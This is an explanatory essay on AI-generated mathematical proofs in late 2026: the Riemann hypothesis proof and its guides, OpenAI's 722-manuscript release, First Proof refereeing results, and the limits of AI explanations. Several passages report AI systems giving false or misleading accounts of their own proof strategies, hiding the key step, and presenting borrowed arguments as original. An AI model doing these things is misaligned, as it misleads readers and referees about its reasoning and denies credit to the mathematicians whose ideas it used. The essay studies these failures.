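| Guide to the original proof | Rubinstein, with Claude, Codex and Gemini | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind the main inequality |
| Outline of the shortened proof | Rubinstein | 45 pages | The details that an outline omits |
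| Readable account | Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, with Claude | 73 pages | Steps that the account identifies one by one |
| Atlas | Naskręcki, with AI help | 14 components | Most of the arithmetic, with links to the Lean code |

McBurnett, who lists all four, credits AI with much of the searching, cross-checking and drafting behind them. The three models wrote the text of Rubinstein's guide at his direction, and Claude drafted Adriazola's account in the same way.

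Rubinstein's guide shows how quickly an explanation can be written with AI. The first version, dated November 21, had 164 pages, and the next day's had 265. The new material included the objects used in the construction, the lemniscate case and a census of the published results that the Lean proof draws on. A person writing alone would have needed months to produce this much text on an unfamiliar argument.

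The extra 101 pages reduce the main inequality, which Rubinstein calls (M), to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, but they do not prove (M). The guide marks which inputs come from Lean. This is progress, because a specialist can try to prove one of the thirteen statements without knowing the Lean code.

The guide's treatment of the other half is more satisfying. It derives the hypothesis from (M) and two estimates for Dirichlet characters, the periodic functions used to build Dirichlet L-functions. It proves both estimates for suitable auxiliary primes, using published theorems. So Rubinstein's and Naskręcki's independent efforts both reached the point where the analysis does not depend on Alpöge's code.

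Naskręcki is similarly open about where the atlas depends on the formal proof. Readers can click on a step in the arithmetic and see the exact line of Lean that establishes it. They can be sure the step is right because the kernels accepted the complete proof, but only some of these steps were also checked separately. The link to the code shows where a fact comes from, but doesn't explain why anyone would expect it to hold.

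The shorter accounts are probably more useful for most readers. Few people will study 265 pages that change daily, but a number theorist could read Adriazola's 73 pages in a week and then know which steps to ask an expert about. The same goes for Rubinstein's 45 pages, and the proof they describe is simpler. Both accounts work best as introductions, since neither was meant to replace the formal proof.

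### What experts could explain by early December

Experts also wanted to hear about the proof from one another. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre at Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. By then the guide and the atlas had been online for more than a week. They may have come anyway because, as William Thurston observed, specialists learn a proof much faster from a talk than from a paper.

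*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) appeared the next day with a shorter treatment of the analysis. It builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein and needs the prime sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. These values are enough because sampling the sum there preserves every pole to the right of $\tfrac12$, so a zero that violated the hypothesis would still show up. The paper also restates the remaining arithmetic more simply, as an estimate on a single vector space, but it does not derive the arithmetic bound itself, as its abstract emphasizes.

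Holtz and Rubinstein can therefore explain nearly the same part of the proof. Both can show how the zeros of $\zeta$ are tied to the size of a prime sum, and both have simplified that part since November, but neither derives the bound on the prime sum from known results. Schiller is even more cautious and says the audit does not identify the mathematical mechanism of the proof at all.

Alpöge could explain where the idea came from, how it relates to Stepanov's method, and why he and Claude tried chains of theta lifts. But for the steps in which Claude had been the expert, he was paraphrasing Claude's summary, and he warned that those descriptions might make no sense. This is unusual, because the author of a proof is normally the person others can ask about it.

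Liu claims to have gone furthest. The paper, more than 550 pages long, follows Sernau's arrangement and sets out to prove the generalized hypothesis in full, using only published mathematics and none of the Lean code. If it is right, ordinary mathematics can fill all thirteen gaps in Rubinstein's guide, and a patient specialist could follow every step of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a computer.

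As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is correct. A fatal error is less likely than in a new argument of this length, because Liu follows a proof that several kernels accepted. But somebody still has to read the paper, and a few weeks is not much time for 550 pages that combine so many specialities.

Liu's page count also shows how unreliable the earlier guesses were. Jay had assumed that 14.7 million lines correspond to 250,000 pages of ordinary mathematics, and so estimated that the compact edition would come to fewer than 1,300 pages. With Landymore's figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. The actual paper's length falls between the two estimates.

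Even a correct paper of that length might not give people the understanding that Buzzard found missing. They could follow each step but would also want to know which of the 550 pages contain the idea, which are bookkeeping, and whether the long chain of lifts is essential or only the first device that worked. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number fields, an early sign that it can be reused, though the extension assumes three published theorems.

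Alpöge expects the proof to become much shorter. According to McBurnett, he thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts for it and sees any real difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". Sernau's group removed more than 99% of the code almost at once in the first weeks, which supports Alpöge's prediction about length, but no one who has explained the proof so far claims to have found better concepts for the arithmetic.

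## Refereeing AI-written papers with AI help

Dozens of people worked on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at once. Six weeks earlier, on October 6, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone yet. Specialists had to referee the papers after publication rather than before.

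A referee asks whether a paper is correct, whether its result matters, whether its ideas are new, and whether it credits the people who had them first. In October and November, AI tools were good at finding errors but much less useful for the other questions.

### The release and its corrections

OpenAI put the manuscripts in a public repository that keeps every earlier version of each paper and has a history page for corrections. News reports rounded the number of results up or down. Constantin's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (2026) and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) give the repository's own figures. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) adds the number of formal proofs, and Leech and colleagues add the number of repairs.

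| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Groups of results | 372 |
| Manuscripts on October 6 | 722 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn on October 7 | 3 |
| Main results with a formal proof | 300, for the remaining 719 manuscripts |
| Other proofs repaired by October 10 | 14 |

OpenAI reports formal proofs for 42% of the manuscripts, not of the problems. About 420 manuscripts had no formal proof, and OpenAI warned that some of those could have issues. The company claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%, so a paper about a famous conjecture may prove less than readers expect.

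The three withdrawn papers shared one mistake, a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction the other two relied on. One of the three is about Weil classes, a test case for the Hodge conjecture. Proof checkers are very good at catching this kind of mistake, so presumably none of the three papers had a complete formal proof.

Other papers in the release also depend on one another. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page paper uses two new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either result by October 10. It makes sense to referee the papers that prove such results first, since an error in one would undermine any paper that uses it.

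Fourteen repairs in four days is not alarming, and Leech and colleagues call repairs normal in such research, but the figure includes only errors that somebody had already found. Rerunning the formal proofs is easier than finding errors. McBurnett downloaded all the proofs and checked them with a computer, though he says he understood none of them.

Referees had little information besides the papers themselves. Constantin reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI published the prompt and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results. A week earlier, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI had not released the model that wrote the papers, so readers had to use other models to help explain them.

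### Deciding what to read

Two days after the release, the blog Proofs and Prompts began to collect mathematicians' first responses. In its *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu describes waking up to many messages with the same PDF and going straight to the section on group theory, which listed almost every major open problem in the field. Wu could tell at once which answers were unexpected. Wu found it "not so surprising, perhaps" that the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture is false, but could hardly believe that the model had completely solved the Boone–Higman conjecture, which is about groups where an algorithm can decide whether two products are equal.

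Sorting like this takes minutes because mathematicians have already spent decades deciding which problems matter. Henry Wilton writes in the same collection that open problems have the value mathematicians have given them. But sorting by problem ranks only the theorems. A famous conjecture can have a fairly routine proof, and the most useful new idea in the release may be in a paper about a little-known problem.

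Wilton cared about at least thirteen of the problems but had not yet looked at any of the proofs in detail. From a quick glance, the papers seemed to vary wildly in quality, and Wilton expected checking and digesting them to take months.

Roman Sauer looked at OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335 and found one of his own tricks in both. The trick is to replace a manifold, a space that looks flat at small scales, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. Both solutions also use the papers in which Sauer and others developed it. He wrote that the two problems "could not be farther apart". He could recognize the idea quickly because he had used it himself, but another referee might have thought it was new.

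Some people made guides to the papers. By October 7, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, covered 188 papers in 103 groups, about a quarter of the release. It lists the abstracts by field and marks each group that has a formal proof. The marked groups are a good place to start for readers who want a theorem to use, and the rest for readers looking for mistakes. On October 8, Frank Calegari, the number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage, published a digest of some of the results.

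### Weeks on one proof

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who is married to Aaronson, had been working on one of the problems since about 2009. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed, concerns systems of equations such as

$$x_1-x_2=3,\qquad x_2-x_3=5,$$

in arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. If all the equations can hold together, finding a solution is easy. You choose a value for $x_1$, work out $x_2$ from the first equation, and continue from there. A few bad equations ruin this method, because a wrong value leads to more wrong values. The conjecture is that for a large enough $p$, even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

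OpenAI's proof turns a logical formula into a system of equations and needs two guarantees about the result. The first, completeness, is that if some choice of true and false values makes the formula true, then some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations. The second, soundness, is that if no choice does, then no assignment satisfies more than a small fraction of them. The parts of the construction need similar guarantees, so a specialist looks for these guarantees first.

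On the night of the release, Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's publicly released model, for the completeness and soundness of the paper's noise gadget. Astra assembled them from claims scattered across the paper. She told Aaronson that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She mainly wanted to know what each part was supposed to do, rather than whether the theorem was true, because there was a Lean proof. A model that could search the whole paper at once saved her a lot of time.

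Even so, Aaronson (2026) recounts in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that Moshkovitz spent nearly all her time on the proof for the next few weeks, working with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, other colleagues and Astra. She gave two talks on it at the Simons Institute in Berkeley at the end of October, and a three-hour public lecture in Austin on November 4, which nearly 200 people attended in person or online.

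Her descriptions of the proof changed as she came to understand it. Its main innovation is a code, here meaning a redundant way of writing down a value so that a few random checks can expose cheating. On the first night she called the code "some alien craziness". By the end of October she called it "Hadamard with a noise test", after the Hadamard code that specialists already knew. In the lecture she explained exactly where earlier attempts with the Hadamard code and the long code had got stuck, and how the new code gets past the obstacle. She had also picked out smaller ideas that could be useful elsewhere, such as a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

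That took one of the world's leading experts about three and a half weeks, with excellent collaborators and AI help. The lecture did not reach the soundness analysis, which is usually the harder half of such a proof, and experts were still working on clearer written versions on November 10. At that pace, one team would need about 25 years to go through all 372 groups in the release. But many teams can work at once, and most of the other proofs are probably easier.

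Things went more smoothly with a conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. In early November a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had obtained with an internal Claude model. Within days, four theoretical computer scientists had written a clear exposition of it. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had read and understood it. It surely helped that there was only one proof to read, not hundreds.

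### The zero-free strip

Number theorists were most surprised by a 199-page proof about the zeros of the zeta function. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) calls it a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" and opens with Alex Kontorovich saying that for a human, it "would be an instant Fields Medal".

The zeros that matter for the Riemann hypothesis lie in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a sliver along each edge of the strip, and the slivers get narrower higher up. OpenAI's theorem is that neither $\zeta$ nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above $\tfrac78$. By symmetry, $\zeta$ has no zeros with real part between 0 and $\tfrac18$ either, so the theorem excludes its zeros from a quarter of the strip.

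It also gives a better bound, roughly $x^{7/8}$, on how far the number of primes below $x$ can be from the usual estimate. When $x$ is one trillion, the bound is about 32 billion, which is useless because there are only 37.6 billion primes in that range. But the bound shrinks relative to the number of primes as $x$ grows, and when $x$ is $10^{100}$ it is less than a ten-billionth of that number, ignoring constants and logarithms.

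It also follows in one line that there are no Siegel zeros. A Siegel zero is a hypothetical zero of a Dirichlet L-function at a real number extremely close to 1, and the result rules out real zeros greater than $\tfrac78$. Number theorists had spent much of the past century working around the possibility that Siegel zeros exist, and Leech and colleagues note that many theorems no longer need to assume that they don't.

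The theorem was easy to verify. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of $\zeta$, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended theorem, and somebody else repeated the Lean check within days. Experts also quickly judged its importance. Tim Santens had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Calegari, whose digest Leech and colleagues quote, called it an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

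Originality was harder to judge. The paper introduces a new sieve, a method of estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of small primes, but modestly describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues quote a reader who thought there was "nothing much" original in it, which isn't necessarily a criticism. Combining the two methods is a major idea if specialists had tried for years and failed, but it may be a lucky one if nobody had thought of trying. An AI system can list a paper's methods and their sources, but specialists know better what they tried and gave up on, since they rarely publish failed attempts.

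The paper is also easier to referee than most of the other papers in the release. It did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more than three hours of computing. A person also edited the text to make it more readable.

Forty-five days later, Alpöge's proof that all these zeros have real part $\tfrac12$ immediately implied the theorem that none has real part above $\tfrac78$. The Lean check is still valid, but a referee in December would recommend the 199 pages only for their method.

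### Masullo's 940 pages

Alessandro Masullo's rival proof, written without AI, was 940 pages long and came out on the same day as Alpöge's. About ninety people worked on it in a public project with their coding agents, programs that write and run code on their own. McBurnett reports that by the end of November they had formalized the manuscript in Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

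Many of the 293 false statements, about one for every three pages, may be easy to repair. For example, "Every prime number is odd" is false because 2 is prime, but adding "greater than 2" fixes it. An author often has the right condition in mind and forgets to write it down. A large number of such slips shows that a manuscript needs work, but doesn't by itself show that the main theorem can't be proved.

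The remaining step is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, meaning that each implies the other, so proving the step would also prove the hypothesis. An argument that takes the step for granted is circular, because it assumes the hypothesis it is meant to prove.

This can be hard to see in a long manuscript, because the equivalent statement need not mention zeros at all. Schoenfeld's bound on the error in counting primes follows from the Riemann hypothesis, and the hypothesis follows from the bound. Suppose an author uses that bound on page 500 as if it were an ordinary fact about primes, and deduces on page 940 that all the zeros are where they should be. Every deduction in between may be valid, but the author assumed the conclusion on page 500. (This is only an illustration and not the step in Masullo's manuscript.)

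A proof may still pass through an equivalent statement, provided it proves that statement independently. Alpöge's proof does something close to this. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a sum over primes. A bound of this kind would also follow from the hypothesis, but his Lean code proves the bound without assuming the hypothesis.

The hypothesis now has a proof, so Masullo's step is also true. Someone could correct the 293 statements, cite Alpöge's theorem at the missing step, and get a formal proof that Lean accepts. But that proof would add nothing, because it would assume its own conclusion.

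Formalization is a good way to find such a step, because Lean's list of axioms shows when the final theorem depends on something unproved. The project also had to prove that the step and the hypothesis imply each other. This equivalence tells the author much more than a report of a gap would, because it shows that no minor repair, such as adding a lemma, can fill the gap.

The project refereed a 940-page manuscript in about ten days, while Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture took its referees four years. McBurnett is probably right that no journal could match that speed. But ninety people volunteered because the manuscript addressed the most famous open problem in mathematics. As many are unlikely to volunteer for each of the roughly 420 papers in OpenAI's release that lack a formal proof.

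The corrections also don't show that OpenAI's model makes fewer mistakes than Masullo. The project examined his manuscript line by line and counted individual statements. The figures for OpenAI's release, three papers withdrawn and 14 proofs repaired, cover only the problems that readers and the company had noticed in four days, so nobody knows how many statements in the other papers are false as printed.

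A completed formalization also does not show whether any of the 940 pages are worth keeping. Mathematicians know many statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and a new one can be interesting if it connects the zeros to an unexpected subject. Someone who knows the field has to read Masullo's reduction to find out whether it does this.

### Whose idea it was

Formal checking does not help with attribution, as OpenAI's smaller release in August had already shown. One of its ten results improves the best upper bound on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space. According to Scientific American, the proof depends on an argument that was presented as original but had first appeared in a 2016 paper by the mathematician Miller and a collaborator. Miller accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing his research and thinks the problem is "completely systematic".

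All ten August results had Lean certificates, as OpenAI announced at the time, but the certificates could not have exposed the missing credit. Lean's kernel checks a borrowed proof the same way it checks a new one, and the proof object doesn't record who came up with the ideas.

The October papers cited earlier work, but not always usefully. Moshkovitz found many of the citations in the Unique Games paper irrelevant and confusing. The paper referred to earlier constructions without discussing why they could work despite known impossibility results. Such an explanation is often the most informative part of a citation for a specialist, because it shows how the new proof avoids the obstacle that stopped earlier attempts.

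Sauer and Miller each recognized an argument because they had worked on it. Relying on such recognition is a poor way to check 722 manuscripts, because mathematicians read the papers in their own field, and the model used Sauer's trick on two problems that had little to do with each other. AI could probably help by searching the literature for similar arguments, a task that suits a language model better than a proof checker. A person would still have to decide whether a similar argument is the same idea or only uses the same standard tools.

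OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases. The October papers name no human authors, and Wilton complains that the company did not submit them to journals. A journal editor would normally look for a referee who knows the earlier work well enough to recognize a borrowed argument, but nobody has been assigned to do that for these papers.

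## How far AI explanations of proofs can be trusted

Dana Moshkovitz could rely on Lean to verify that the Unique Games theorem was true, but not to verify what GPT-6 Astra told her about the proof. Even when explanations are written inside a Lean file, they are comments, which Lean doesn't check. So a theorem can have a valid formal proof and a wrong explanation of why it is true.

### A true theorem with a false explanation

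If $p$ is a prime above 3, then 24 divides $p^2-1$. The primes 5, 7 and 11, for example, give 24, 48 and 120. The proof starts from

$$p^2-1=(p-1)(p+1).$$

Since $p$ is odd, $p-1$ and $p+1$ are consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. One of the three numbers $p-1$, $p$ and $p+1$ must also be a multiple of 3, and it can't be $p$. The product is therefore a multiple of both 8 and 3, and so of 24.

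Suppose a chatbot says that 24 divides $p^2-1$ for every prime $p>3$ because a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself. That sounds plausible, but the proof only uses the fact that neither 2 nor 3 divides $p$. The result also holds for 25, which isn't prime, since $25^2-1=624=26\times24$. A reader who believed the chatbot would expect the result to fail for 25.

An explanation can also be empty. The chatbot might say that $p^2-1$ factors as $(p-1)(p+1)$ and that the structure of the primes forces 24 to divide the product. The factorization is correct, but the rest only restates the theorem in grander words. An empty explanation is harder to catch than a false one because it makes no prediction that could fail.

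In June 2026 a referee reviewed an AI system's answer to a research problem. The proof was correct in all its technical details, but halfway through, the answer included a description of its strategy that the referee called "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description".

### First Proof

The referee was working for First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organizers ran four AI systems themselves, allowing each system one attempt and 24 hours, with no human help.

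One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times. ProofCouncil, from a team mostly at ETH Zurich, and a harness from UCLA mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had technical faults during the run.

Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system wrote each one. The editors judged five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected the other 19. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

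These grades measure correctness. The organizers told referees to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. Referees commented separately on the writing, and their comments often didn't match the grade.

| Solution | Verdict | Referees on the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Minor revisions, for missing citations | The best of the four, perhaps slightly better than a typical human solution |
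| Problem 1, UCLA | Minor revisions, for missing citations | Sometimes too pedantic to follow, with an unhelpful overview |
| Problem 6, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Essentially flawless | The human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out" |
| Problem 7, ProofCouncil | Essentially flawless | Close to how a mathematician would write it |
| Problem 7, UCLA | Minor revisions, though the arguments are correct | Far too long, and never defines a word it uses throughout |
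| Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Rejected | Lucid and readable, but the most crucial step is missing |

The last row should worry anyone who learns from AI-written mathematics, because a reader judging by clarity would have trusted the solution to Problem 8 more than the correct solution to Problem 6. The Problem 8 solution read well until the hard step, where it offered one vague paragraph about standard arguments and cited important books unrelated to the claim.

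In October the project scored exposition separately. Five systems tried ten new problems, and thirty reviewers graded correctness, exposition and attribution (First Proof, 2026). Correctness scores ran from $-1$ to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). ProofCouncil, now built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and Astra on its own solved seven.

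A third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil raised that to seven but cost $1,888 in total, compared with Astra's $36, so spending more on computing can improve references. The June batch had no separate score for exposition, so the two batches can't be compared to see whether the writing has improved.

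### What the explanations leave out

The June referees repeatedly found that AI solutions covered routine steps in great detail and rushed the hardest ones. One solution to Problem 9 explains that $(d-1)-b=d-b-1$. Tao describes the same pattern and adds that AI writing sometimes actively obscures the new part of an argument. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité who uses language models a lot in research, also complains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that the models hide the key point "in a turn of phrase".

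Citing a theorem incorrectly can also hide the hard step. Problem 5 asks whether a heat equation with random disturbances can have more than one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT correctly identified the "key point" and then cited a theorem to settle it. The theorem holds for almost every starting state, but ChatGPT applied it to all of them. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. A reader who learned the proof from this solution would know which step matters but misunderstand why it holds.

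AI solutions also miss connections to earlier work, and the harm can go beyond failing to credit it. In Problem 3, some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is switched on independently with probability $p$. The problem is to find every $p$ for which, whatever the weights, the active ones have at least probability $p$ of adding up to at least $p$. The value $p=0.4$ fails because, with three equal weights, at least two have to be on to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is only 35.2%.

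ProofCouncil proved that the inequality holds when $p$ is $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac14$ and so on, and for a second family of fractions that seems to be new. Its main tool was a version of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is about how many groups of numbers in a list must have a non-negative sum. ProofCouncil didn't mention the conjecture in its solution. If it had, it could have used a published theorem by Pokrovskiy to cover every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. That range is tiny, but it contains infinitely many values outside ProofCouncil's two families.

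Tao also complains that AI prose can be too smooth. In a human-written proof, the parts the author found difficult usually show, perhaps through an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, or a paragraph the author has clearly rewritten several times. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it helps readers see where to slow down. If an AI presents every step as equally easy, the text becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from".

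Tao illustrates this with a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. By struggling through such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought. But Tao was an exceptional reader, and hard papers can also drive people away, as Thurston's did in foliation theory.

Readers who struggle with a proof can learn which step is hard, but authors can also tell them directly. The First Proof contributors did this in statements they wrote before the test. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set Problem 3, wrote that one of their arguments was nontrivial but that spotting the connection with the conjecture mattered more. An AI can write a similar statement about any proof, but the statement is useful only if it identifies the right step.

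### Accounts of how an AI found its proof

Another contributor, Sucharit Sarkar, said that he and his co-authors took about an hour to prove that every loop in a certain kind of space can shrink to a point. They then spent two or three hours trying to prove the same for spheres. When they looked for a counterexample, they found one immediately, "much to their disappointment". Readers can learn from this honest account of the search that the obvious method doesn't extend to spheres, and that the counterexample is easy to find once someone looks.

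OpenAI publishes documents meant to do something similar for AI-generated proofs. It released "reasoning walkthroughs" with its August results. For ten of the October results, it published summaries that it calls "reasoning traces". Leech and colleagues object to that name because the summaries are compressed. A real trace would be the original working, like the passages Alon and colleagues quoted from the reasoning on the unit distance problem.

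A summary can give good mathematical reasons for an approach, and readers can check them. For example, an expert can work out whether a simpler construction fails because some quantity grows too fast. But the expert can't confirm that the model tried the simpler construction, or that it abandoned it for that reason. Henry Yuen found a leap of intuition in one such summary, but readers can't tell whether the model made that leap or the summary left out the steps in between.

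The published proof may also have been produced in several stages. OpenAI says in *first proof submissions*, its entry for the project's first batch, that it had its model go back and forth with ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. Readers of the final text can't see the rejected attempts or tell which ideas came up during the exchange with ChatGPT.

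Logs and repeated runs are better evidence of how a model found a proof than the model's own explanation. First Proof publishes the logs of the systems it tests. Jiang and colleagues distinguish rerunning the process that produced a proof from reconstructing its argument independently. If a model reached the same idea through the same failed approach in ten separate runs, that approach would probably be part of how it finds the proof. Outsiders couldn't run this test on the October papers because OpenAI had not released the model. Even complete logs may miss things that influenced the model but that it didn't write down.

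People who only want to learn the mathematics don't need the true history of how it was found. The derivation of Alpöge's map from the polynomial $x+x^2y$ is a good way to teach the Jacobian counterexample, whether or not Claude found it that way. The history matters more to someone who wants to know how the AI works, or whether it took the idea from an earlier paper.

### Asking other models

When a model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads the argument critically. The other models' objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat agreement between models as confirmation, because their errors are not independent.

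Suppose, for illustration, that each of three models misses one error in ten. If they miss errors independently, all three miss only one error in 1,000. But if 8% of errors come from a misconception that all the models share, all three miss at least 80 in 1,000.

On Problem 3, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT both relied on the same two claims: a comparison of weighted sums with simple averages and an estimate for the binomial distribution. Both cited earlier papers that don't contain these claims. The referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA version of the comparison. A reader who took the two answers as independent confirmation would have accepted two wrong proofs. Both systems ran on the same model, so it makes sense to ask models from different companies, although those may also share training data and make similar mistakes.

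When an AI checks a proof, its objections are more useful than its agreement because a person can check an objection directly. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs of propositions from Euclid, and two experts confirmed 26 of them. The other three were false alarms, raised because the proofs left out cubes. The proofs in Thomas Heath's edition, which the AI used for comparison, also deal with cubes, but the propositions are only about squares. The small number of false alarms is encouraging, but the result doesn't show how many errors the AI missed.

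Experts' reports can be used to test whether a checker misses errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds such a test from the second batch of First Proof. It leaves out one error-ridden system, then drops nearly half of the remaining solutions because the referees disagreed about them. Of the 16 proofs left, 13 are flawed. A checker that rejected everything would be right about 13 of the 16, so the test also records which passage contains each error and what is wrong with it.

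### Linking claims to the formal proof

A writer can also tie each claim in an explanation to the line of Lean that proves it, as Bartosz Naskręcki does in his atlas of the Riemann hypothesis proof. This protects readers against some of the errors that worry Idrissi most, such as an extra assumption that goes unnoticed or a theorem used where it doesn't apply, because Lean would reject both.

Links to Lean can't show that the writer chose the right claims. In the example with 24, an explanation could link the factorization of $p^2-1$ to a line of Lean and never mention the multiples of 4 and 3. Every sentence would be true, but the reader wouldn't know why the theorem holds.

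A claim that a theorem holds "because" of some condition needs a different test. To check whether the theorem about 24 depends on $p$ being prime, one can replace that condition in Lean with a weaker one, that neither 2 nor 3 divides $p$. The theorem can still be proved, so the chatbot's explanation was wrong. For a research result, a proof under the weaker condition may be hard to find, and failing to find one doesn't show whether the original condition is needed. This method also cannot test the empty explanation, which names no condition to change.

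### Testing the reader

It may be easier to test the reader than the explanation. Someone who has just read about $p^2-1$ could be asked, without a chatbot to help, whether 24 divides $n^2-1$ when $n$ is 35 and when $n$ is 27. A reader who thinks that only primes work will say no to both. That is wrong for 35, since $35^2-1=51\times24$, and right for 27, since $27^2-1=728$ is not a multiple of 24. Whoever sets the questions needs to know which answers a misunderstanding would produce. If the questions had been about 29 and 31, which are both prime, a reader who believed the false explanation would have answered correctly.

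Tao thinks authors shouldn't publish a research paper, even with a formal proof, unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on the result with correct attributions. This is a strict rule for publication, and it would have held back Alpöge's proof. The talk works better as a test of understanding, provided the audience asks questions. A speaker can memorize an AI-written script, but it is much harder to prepare for a specialist who asks what happens if one of the theorem's conditions is dropped.

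A talk or a few questions can't show whether AI explanations in general help people understand or only make them feel that they do. First Proof doesn't measure this either, because its referees judged the texts and not what readers learned from them. The referees were also experts, who could notice a missing step that a student would overlook.

A controlled study would randomly assign readers either an AI explanation or a human one. The readers would rate their own understanding, then put the text away and try a new problem that needs the same method. If the AI group felt more confident but solved no more problems, its confidence would be misplaced. Problem 6 from the June batch would suit such a study because ChatGPT's correct solution follows the same general strategy as the human one, so the two texts differ mainly in how they explain it.

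## The argument that human understanding is the scarce resource

Under Terence Tao's rule, that nobody should publish a proof they can't explain in a talk, AI-generated results would have to wait until people caught up with them. The rule makes sense if understanding is what mathematics is short of. The argument that it is has four premises:

1. AI makes proofs cheap to find.
2. AI makes proofs cheap to check.
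3. AI does not make it equally cheap for people to understand proofs.
4. The value of mathematics depends on people understanding it.

If all four are true, mathematics advances only as fast as people can understand new results, however many proofs the machines produce.

Tao describes the change as a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". When proofs were scarce, it made sense for journals, prizes and hiring committees to reward whoever found one. He expects these institutions to work badly once proofs are plentiful. Some of the strain predates AI, since the literature was already growing and major proofs were getting longer and more specialized. But Tao expects backlogs at every stage, including checking and refereeing, so even if he is right, the main bottleneck could be something other than understanding.

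### Why the slowest stage limits the gain

Suppose, as an invented example, that a result takes 100 hours to find, 20 to check and 30 to understand. If AI makes finding and checking 100 times faster, the total falls from 150 hours to 31.2, of which 30 are spent on understanding.

| | Find | Check | Understand | Total hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 20 | 30 | 150 | 1 |
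| Finding and checking 100 times faster | 1 | 0.2 | 30 | 31.2 | 4.8 times |
| Finding and checking 1,000 times faster | 0.1 | 0.02 | 30 | 30.12 | 5.0 times |
| Finding and checking 100 times faster, understanding twice as fast | 1 | 0.2 | 15 | 16.2 | 9.3 times |
| Finding 100 times faster, nothing else faster | 1 | 20 | 30 | 51 | 2.9 times |

Even if finding and checking took no time at all, the 30 hours of understanding would remain, so the gain could never exceed $150/30=5$. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 result about computers with many processors. If a share $h$ of the work stays as slow as before and the rest becomes $k$ times faster, the gain is

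$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/k}.$$

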